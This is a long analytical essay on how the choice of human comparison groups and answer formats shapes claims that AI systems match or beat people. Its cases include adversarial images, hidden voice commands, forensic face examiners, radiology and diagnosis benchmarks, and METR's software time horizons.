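The dispute over whether people can read images made to fool machines shows how much the answer options matter. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used 48 patterns that a network had confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. The researchers who made such patterns had called some of them totally unrecognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone asked people online to guess which label the machine had chosen or, in one version, to label the pattern themselves.

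People picked the network's label 74% of the time when choosing between it and one random alternative. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to the 88% figure. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a person who matched the network on only two patterns counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two versions with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the patterns.

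Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own tests on ten of the patterns. For each pattern, one group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones. Another 100 chose between the network's label and three that the researchers had picked because they shared some visible feature with the pattern. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, these alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

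| Answers on offer | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Network's label and three random labels, ten patterns | 50% | 25% |
| Network's label and three similar labels, ten patterns | 28.5% | 25% |

Both ways of choosing the alternatives affect the result. Random ones are often so unlike the pattern that people can rule them out by colour alone, while similar ones are hard to rule out because the researchers chose them for that purpose. In the test with all 48 labels, which depends less on such choices, people agreed with the network about five times as often as they would by chance, but still disagreed on nine patterns out of ten.

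The choice of patterns also affects how often people agree with the network. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and the least convincing of five patterns. New groups then tried to label the chosen patterns. They agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing patterns and below chance on the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also generated new patterns that look like television static, and people did no better than chance at labeling them.

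Zhou and Firestone suggested that when people can't read such an image, the limits of the eye may be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object only changes colour or pose, which people can see perfectly well. Neither side's experiments rule out some sensitivity shared by people and networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that even subtle alterations affect people's judgements.

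### Writing down speech or answering questions about it

An open-ended question can also hide what people know. In 2016, security researchers made voice commands that speech-recognition software could follow but that sounded like noise to people, by stripping out features of the sound that the software didn't use. No listener could write down what they heard, and the researchers reported that 0% had understood.

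*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) made new recordings by the same method and replaced transcription with choices between two answers. One hundred people took part in each of five experiments, but the researchers excluded about a quarter of them for reasons such as failing attention checks.

| Task | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech and which is the same speech backwards | 70.6% |
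| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a well-known phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options appearing only after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The sums are the most demanding of these, because a listener who mishears one number will usually get the wrong answer. Hearing only "minus" could still help, since it makes the smaller answer more likely. Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the sums where guessing the smaller answer would be wrong, and people got 67.8% of those right. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 64.6% means they knew about 29% of the answers.

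So 0% greatly understated what people understood, but these scores don't show that people matched the software, which had to work out the words without any options. The phrases were also familiar, and for the missing-word tasks Lepori and Firestone kept the 20 that people had most easily identified as speech in an earlier experiment. A fair comparison of accuracy would give the software the same two options. A fair test of whether people would notice an attack on their phone would play single clips without warning. The closest task to this was the one where people scored 62.2%.

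### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The same problems affect tests of recent vision-language models. A model that answers in words can name anything, so a fixed list of categories limits it only if the test supplies one. When the test does, the options still affect how the model compares with people. In *HumanVQA*, one small model beat people when there were two options and trailed them when there were about four.

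The required answer format can also hide what a model represents. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with people, using human data from earlier studies. One task was to find the odd one out among three objects. Seven openly available models that answer in text did no better than guessing by position. Image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, did better when the researchers checked which two pictures had the most similar numbers. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of what the encoders inside such models capture reaches the written answer.

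The conditions weren't equal, so the result isn't a clear case of competence without performance. The encoders received the three pictures separately, while the models that answer in text received a single image with all three numbered on it. Some of the seven may have failed to read this layout. Stronger models can handle the format, since ten of the 23 commercial models in the study beat the best encoder while answering in text.

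Changing the format can affect human scores just as much. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine language benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. People rated each answer option on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of picking one. Their answers agreed with the benchmarks' labels only 69.7% of the time on average. Many of the labels are doubtful, and a model that picks from a list has taken a different test, so a score of 75% wouldn't show that it is better than people at these tasks.

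Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors and uncertainty. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, for example, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten people in the human data, but only four were as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another's. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The count of four is uncertain because the test used only 80 silhouettes, and Klein and colleagues recommend 1,000 trials for measuring error consistency.

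The human scores come from a study by Geirhos and colleagues in which people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second. The 34 models therefore outscored people who had only a glimpse. Comparing the models with people who can look for longer would require new human data.

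## Face examiners and doctors as expert comparison groups

Most people in the comparisons so far were students, online workers or the researchers themselves. Professionals usually score higher, but scores vary widely among people with the same job title, so "better than an expert" is almost as vague as "superhuman". In a 2018 face-matching test, the best algorithm scored above the median forensic examiner, but about a third of the examiners beat it, and at least one examiner scored below the median student.

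### Twenty pairs of faces

Forensic facial examiners compare photographs of faces, and courts can use their conclusions as evidence. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 57 examiners 20 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people.

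Four other groups took the test. Facial reviewers make faster, less rigorous comparisons, often to give the police a lead. Super-recognizers have exceptional natural ability, and those in the study had either passed a standard test or used the skill at work. Fingerprint examiners have forensic training but no special experience with faces, and students stood in for the general public. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from which the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, where guessing would score about 50%.

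The professionals and super-recognizers had three months to finish the test and could use software tools to examine the photographs. Students did it in one session. An earlier test had given examiners at most 30 seconds per pair, although a real case can take them days or weeks. Phillips and colleagues used only 20 pairs because the examiners were willing to compare that many with their usual care.

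Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 judged the same pairs. The table sets each group beside the algorithm closest to its median.

| Group | People | Median | Share above the 95th percentile of students | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 93% | 53% | Second 2017 algorithm, 96% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 87% | 36% | First 2017 algorithm, 85% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 83% | 46% | First 2017 algorithm, 85% |
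| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 76% | 17% | 2016 algorithm, 76% |
| Students | 31 | 68% | 5%, by definition | 2015 algorithm, 68% |

In two years, algorithms went from the level of students to the level of examiners. The 2016 algorithm scored above students but well below examiners, so whether it counted as above human level depended on which group it was compared with.

Individual scores varied widely around the medians. All three groups of face specialists included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The differences between the three specialist groups could be due to chance. The best algorithm beat 73 of the 100 specialists, but 35% of examiners, 23% of super-recognizers and 13% of reviewers outscored it.

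Twenty pairs are too few to show that the best algorithm is better than the median examiner. The area under the curve is the share of comparisons in which a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair. With 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, there are 96 such comparisons, so the algorithm's three-point lead amounts to about three of them. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around the algorithm's score extends about nine points either way. Phillips and colleagues reasonably conclude that the algorithm matched the examiners.

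The researchers also chose the pairs for their difficulty. They looked for pairs that students and algorithms from 2006 had got wrong, then used examiners' results from the 30-second test to find the hardest. Everyone would score higher on ordinary pairs, and the gaps between groups might differ too. Several of the researchers had built the algorithms, and their university was seeking a patent on parts of the two best.

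### Pooled judgements

Forensic laboratories often have several examiners review a comparison. To imitate this, Phillips and colleagues picked members of a group at random and averaged their ratings. The table gives the median result.

| Whose ratings | Median |
|---|---|
| One examiner | 93% |
| Two reviewers | 93% |
| Two super-recognizers | 98% |
| Three super-recognizers | 100% |
| Four examiners | 100% |
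| Ten fingerprint examiners | 97% |
| Ten students | 88% |
| One examiner and the best algorithm | 100% |

Pooling helped every group, but ten students together still did worse than one examiner. A large panel of untrained people is therefore a poor substitute for experts on this task. The best algorithm scored higher than a typical examiner but lower than a typical pool of four examiners, which got all 20 pairs right. A perfect score on 20 pairs doesn't mean such a pool never errs.

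One examiner and the best algorithm did better together than two examiners, which suggests that people and the algorithm tend to make mistakes on different pairs of faces. Combining an examiner's judgments with the 2015 algorithm's gave no benefit.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports how real laboratory teams did on a similar test, the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. It also had 20 pairs of faces, and the laboratories had two months to complete it. Ten open-source networks averaged 87.6%, 37 super-recognizers 88.0% and 16 examiners working alone 91.0%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Novices averaged 76.2%. The 19 laboratories, which each submitted one set of answers from a team of two to seven people, averaged 97.4%, almost ten points above the networks.

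### Narrow skills and uneven experts

Examiners and super-recognizers reach similar scores in different ways. Towler and colleagues report that examiners outperformed students when they had 30 seconds to view each pair of faces, but not when they had two. Super-recognizers were already accurate after two seconds. On the proficiency test, examiners took an average of 8.7 hours, or 26 minutes a pair, while super-recognizers took 1.1 hours. A baseline with a two-second limit would have shown no benefit from the examiners' training.

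The two groups also make different mistakes. Many of the super-recognizers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person, which could put an innocent person in prison. The examiners made no such errors on the proficiency test and called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that examiners used the whole rating scale while super-recognizers mostly used the confident ends. The area under the curve depends only on the order in which a person ranks the pairs, so it does not measure this caution.

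Perceptual expertise is narrower than people often assume. Seven super-recognizers whom Towler and colleagues tested in detail beat ordinary people by about three standard deviations on tests with unfamiliar faces, but by only 0.9 on matching other things, such as fingerprints and the faces of monkeys and apes. Scimex's *How psychologists helped NSW Police find super-recognisers in its ranks* reports that police super-recognizers were no better than students at remembering the setting in which they had first seen a face. Fingerprint examiners scored only eight points above students in the 2018 study, and their extra time may explain some of that difference. The people who trained on ImageNet were similarly uneven, as they named everyday objects almost perfectly but still confused breeds of dog.

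Years of doing a job don't guarantee skill at it. The average person gets 20–30% of such face comparisons wrong, and passport officers have shown similar error rates. Officers rarely find out when they have let through someone with another person's passport, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Examiners seem to gain their skill from training and deliberate practice, where they can find out what they got wrong. Super-recognizers are an exception, since their ability appears to be largely inherited. They are also rare, and Towler and colleagues had to screen 1,600 people with three tests to recruit 24 of them.

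A baseline from "professionals" could therefore come from people who are no better than the public, or who are excellent at a related but different task. A separate skill test is better evidence of a comparison group's ability than its job title.

### Face recognition since 2018

Algorithms have kept improving, and some of their tasks have no realistic human equivalent. NIST (2018) found that software searching a large database for another photograph of the same person failed 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), modern systems err about once in 1,000 attempts in controlled settings such as passport checks, though the rate varies with conditions. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* describes a network that surpassed people at telling identical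 twins apart, but people who live with a pair of twins would be a much stronger comparison group for that pair.

These results don't carry over to surveillance pictures, where accuracy is lower and harder to measure. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail because software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood and the police arrested him without corroborating evidence. The photographs in the 2018 study were nearly frontal and came from a good camera, so parity with examiners on those pairs is weak evidence of accuracy in such a case. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that face recognition systems make more errors on some groups, including Black people, women and older people.

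A human check may not catch these errors. When the police search a database, the software returns the faces most similar to the suspect's, and a person must choose among these lookalikes. In Towler and colleagues' comparison of results on such a test, students were right 46% of the time, examiners 69% and super-recognizers 76%. Human accuracy on pictures the software has already selected is the relevant score for deciding whether to keep a person in the process, and it will be lower than accuracy on a random sample.

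### Radiologists and general AI models

In a reader study, doctors interpret a fixed set of scans under test conditions, and researchers score their readings against diagnoses assumed to be correct. The scores depend heavily on which scans the researchers include and on what else the doctors know about each patient.

One favourable result for AI came from quiz cases at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a comparison of seven models with two senior radiologists on 95 questions from the 2024 meeting. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 59%, which statistically matched the radiologists. But with 95 questions, the 95% interval around 59% runs from about 49% to 69%, so a radiologist could be several points better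 than o1 without the test detecting it. Quiz questions are also a narrow sample of a radiologist's work.

Datta and colleagues also mention a stronger claim, that GPT-5 outperformed "pre-licensed medical experts" by 24% on structured tests of medical reasoning. People without a medical licence are an even weaker basis for a claim about doctors than two radiologists are.

Their own study gave the opposite result. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted difficult cases, and two radiologists, each with more than five years of experience, chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. The readers were four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. They worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, as the models did, and had to name the single most specific diagnosis. Experts who didn't know whose answers they were marking gave a full point for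 an exact match and half a point for a partly correct one. The paper has no data on how long the human readers took.

The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These are rough estimates because they come from only 50 cases and four people in each group, but the 53-point gap between radiologists and GPT-5 is far too large to be chance.

The two radiologists' choice of cases may have widened the gap. They accepted a case only if the image alone supported one clear diagnosis and both of them had seen such a case within the past five years. This excludes scans on which a program might detect something radiologists can't see, and favours conditions they know. But a radiologist at work can consult earlier scans and the patient's notes, so 83% probably understates how well these readers would do in a hospital.

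The trainees' overall score of 45% is also inconsistent with their subgroup scores. Datta and colleagues break the results down by type of scan and by part of the body, and the trainees score between 52% and 59% in every subgroup. Unless the researchers calculated the subgroup scores differently, the overall score should be about 55%.

This ten-point discrepancy affects a later claim. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues announced in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a general model had overtaken trainees for the first time. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs in a mode that spends longer on reasoning. Both scores are above 45%, but if the trainees actually scored 55%, the model was about level with them. It still scored at least 26 points below the radiologists.

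On a later, larger version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly closed the gap with a panel of radiologists in the share of correct diagnoses (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*). But the main score also takes confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

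Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence, earning ten points per case under this rule. One is just as confident about the other 80 but gets them all wrong, losing ten points each time and finishing with 400. The other answers "I don't know" to those 80 and keeps 1,200 points, although their accuracy is identical. A score that rewards admitting doubt suits a hospital where a doubtful scan can go to a colleague, but is less relevant where nobody else is available.

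### Rare disease in the clinic, frequent disease in the test

A radiologist who screens apparently healthy people might see a given disease in one scan in 100. To include 50 patients with the disease, a test with the same mix would need 5,000 scans, which is more than most volunteers will read. Researchers therefore usually include a much larger share of patients with the disease, which changes how the volunteers should read the scans.

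A reader with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, whose criterion for calling a scan abnormal is exactly midway between healthy and diseased, detects 84% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm on 16% of healthy ones. If half the patients in a test are ill, 84% of the reader's alarms are correct. If only ten in 1,000 people are ill, the same reader detects about eight of them but also raises false alarms on 157 healthy people, so only one alarm in 20 is correct.

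In the clinic, it makes sense to demand more evidence. If the reader raises the criterion c from 0 to 0.5, about 91 fewer healthy people per 1,000 face further tests, at the cost of 1.5 more missed cases. Under the bell-curve model, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × r)] / d′

where p is the share of patients with the disease and r is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case. For this reader, a rise in p from 1% to 50% lowers the best criterion by 2.3, which is an enormous change. Readers probably shift much less than that in practice. They may also weigh errors differently in a test, where a mistake harms nobody.

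In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Radiologists who know that a test contains many cases of disease have reason to search harder than they would in routine practice.

A program applies the threshold its developers set, however common the disease is. It would therefore be unfair to compare its detection rate in a test where disease is common with radiologists' detection rate in the clinic. The area under the curve avoids most of the problem with the criterion, but not the change in attention. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an area of 89% for a model that detects prostate cancer, measured on data not used to develop it. A hospital using the model would still have to choose a threshold, and the share of alarms that were correct would depend on how common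 cancer was among its patients.

When the task is to name a disease, the right answer depends on how common each disease is. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit a rare disease 20 times better than a common one, but the common one occurs 1,000 times as often. The common disease is then 50 times more likely in a clinic, but the rare one is 20 times more likely in a set of published cases where the two occur equally often. Doctors who answer such a test as they would in a clinic will lose marks for judgements that serve their patients well.

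AI models can have the same difficulty. Datta and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or pulmonary embolism when chest images showed something rarer. They suspect that common conditions dominate the public data models learn from.

### Generalist physicians on the hardest published cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), a Microsoft paper, claimed that AI could outperform doctors at diagnosis. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for their difficulty and teaching value. A physician or an AI system started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers and invented plausible results for tests that the published case didn't mention. Another model marked the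 final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a mark of at least 4 counted as correct.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One lists likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were generalists in hospitals.

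| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o. If all 21 physicians had been equally skilled and each had done 36 cases, the average number, we would expect chance alone to produce a top score of about 33%, so the physicians probably did differ in skill.

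Some possible objections are minor. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 most recent cases, the only ones the physicians saw, than on the full set of 304 used for the table's AI scores. The developers had set these 56 cases aside, and most had appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain much of the lead. Physicians also checked the automatic marking of 112 diagnoses and disagreed with only five of the marks, usually because they were too strict.

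The choice and treatment of the comparison group are harder to defend. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that the cases were extreme, that the physicians were generalists who could neither search the internet nor consult colleagues, and that a company was evaluating its own product. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist. In this test, the doctor had to continue alone and would have received no credit for a sensible referral.

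Nori and colleagues imposed the restrictions because the published cases are online, and a search could have led straight to the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure what physicians could do by themselves. They chose generalists because the cases cover many specialties. They acknowledge that doctors in practice use search engines and textbooks and consult colleagues, and they call their human score a first-order approximation.

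The worry about leaked answers justifies blocking the open internet but not withholding everything else, since the researchers could have provided an offline medical library or let physicians work in pairs. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may also have lowered their scores. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case on cases difficult enough for a leading journal to publish, less than half the time that forensic examiners spent on one pair of faces.

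Nori and colleagues, in a section headed "Explaining superhuman performance", argue that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists. Their system simulates a panel, and its most accurate version combines several panels, so a team would be the closer match. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 cases, almost 14 per case, so the researchers could take a first step toward a team comparison by counting how often the most common human answer was right. A panel of generalists might still lack the specialist knowledge that many cases need, just as ten students together could not match one face examiner.

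The 60-point gap is strong evidence that the system outperforms a generalist who works alone, from memory and fairly quickly, on cases of this kind. Nobody has measured how much of the gap would remain if the doctors could consult reference books and specialist colleagues. Performance on ordinary patients is also unknown, because every patient in the set had a serious condition. Doctors got no credit for being able to recognise a healthy patient, and the researchers could not measure how often the AI would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

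## Software tasks timed on human professionals

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, grades a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, whereas most human baselines record how often people get an answer right. It then reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and finds that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

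METR measures a model's horizon by how long people take to complete the tasks. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. If the people METR timed were unusually slow, every model's horizon is too long.

### How METR timed people

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six take 30 seconds or less, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program marks the answers.

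METR's own employees did the shortest tasks. For the rest, METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for completing it and for being faster than other contractors.

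People made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR dropped the failures and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. A single very slow person affects the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values) less than an ordinary average. An ordinary average would make the task lengths about 25% longer, according to a January 2026 METR note by one of the study's main authors.

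The seven research problems instead gave everyone eight hours to score as high as possible, so METR set the task length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. People could use AI tools on these problems, whereas METR discarded attempts at the other tasks if people used forbidden ones. *WeirdML Time Horizons* argues that AI help makes people faster and so shortens the models' horizons. With a fixed time limit, the help would have raised the pass mark instead, which also makes models look weaker than they would against unaided people.

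### Reading a horizon off a curve

Each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

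Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. METR reported in a March 2026 note that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 if every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counts as a success. The curve fitted to the actual results slopes more gently because the model failed a few easy tasks, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

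Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

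### Five attempts at one task

Suppose five people try the same task, with these invented results:

| Person | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | 1 hour |
| B | Succeeds | 2 hours |
| C | Succeeds | 4 hours |
| D | Gives up | 6 hours |
| E | Gives up | 8 hours |

METR's method uses only the times of A, B and C, which were one, two and four hours. Their geometric mean is two hours, so the task counts as two hours long. But D and E would each have needed more than six hours, if they could have finished at all, so the median of all five times is C's four hours.

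The logarithms of people's times roughly follow a bell curve, so the median and geometric mean of those times are about the same. Using all five attempts therefore doubles the task's estimated length. A model that completes this task half the time gets credit for a two-hour task when it should perhaps get credit for a four-hour one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping failures understates the models' abilities, especially on longer tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

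They dropped the failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others seem to have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. If D and E had left after ten minutes, their attempts would be little evidence of how long the task takes, and two hours would still be a sensible estimate. Even then, it might be somewhat low, since people are more likely to abandon a task that looks long.

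*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47% on METR's data.

### Comparing models with human reliability

Leaving out the failures also hides how often people succeed. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, the human time horizon was about 90 minutes, shorter than o3's 110 minutes. Someone could have used these figures to call o3 superhuman at software tasks in 2025, but they advise against the comparison. They had expected a horizon of around eight hours from people paid for up to eight hours, and they blame the pay scheme for much of the shortfall.

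There is still a good argument for comparing models with people's actual success rates. METR's 50% threshold has no particular connection to human performance, and the contractors' success rate on the longest tasks is about 22%, as estimated from a curve fitted to their results. A model that succeeded on 30% of those tasks would miss the threshold but outperform the people tested.

The alternative is to find the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. If the log-odds of success are a − b × ln(t), with subscript m for the model and h for people, the curves cross at a length t* given by

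ln(t*) = (a_m − a_h) / (b_m − b_h)

When the two slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing point is extremely sensitive to small changes in either slope. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If better motivated people succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing would fall to 36 minutes. With no change in its own answers, the model would go from beating people on tasks of any practical length to losing on anything much longer than half an hour.

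The figure of 444 billion minutes can't be taken literally, because the longest task in the study takes about 30 hours. The calculation shows that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with these contractors under this pay scheme, but not whether it had caught up with people who had a good reason to finish. Still, models were improving so fast that using the stronger human baseline delays the projected date of overtaking people only from early to late 2026.

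### Contractors and maintainers

Contractors also worked on unfamiliar problems. In a separate test, Kwa and colleagues gave them real repairs to make to METR's own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means ready to use and 0.25 means still in need of changes.

| Repair | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
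|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Second | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Third (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, partly because they had to learn about tools that the maintainers already knew. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. For example, the models failed all of about 30 attempts at the fourth repair, which involved adding simple comments to ten files. One might expect that result on a task that takes an hour and a half, but not on one that takes five minutes.

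If the same ratios held for longer work, a task that METR rates at eight hours would take someone who knew the software between half an hour and an hour and a half. The real difference is probably smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge. Four repairs are also too few to give a reliable ratio. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accepts that people who know the software work faster, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. The January note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors even without knowing the software.

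A claim that a model matches "a skilled professional" on eight-hour tasks could therefore be true for a freelancer but false for the employee the freelancer would replace. This error overstates the models' ability, whereas dropping the failed attempts understates it.

### Long tasks with few measured times

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. In the 2025 study, researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks because they had no usable human times for them. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks have no measured time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that by March 2026, when the best models had horizons of several hours, METR's collection included only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours.

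The March note estimates that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Timing more people would reduce the error. Under the note's assumptions, the geometric mean of three successful times has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length.

These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because some tasks are at the top of the list only because a contractor was slow or a researcher guessed too high. The March note estimates the effect on the models' horizons by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to no noise. The result suggests that the best models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, although the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

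Taken at face value, that correction would roughly cancel the 28–47% increase from counting failed attempts, but both adjustments are too uncertain to rely on this. The published margins of error are already wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

The rate of progress is much more certain than any one model's horizon. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, while every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

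An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, for instance if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. The January note replies that even such an error would hardly affect the long-run trend, because the longest task is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The error could still distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025, because those depend mostly on long tasks.

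### The search for suitable people in 2026

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

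Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models have improved at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but remain weaker where success depends on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

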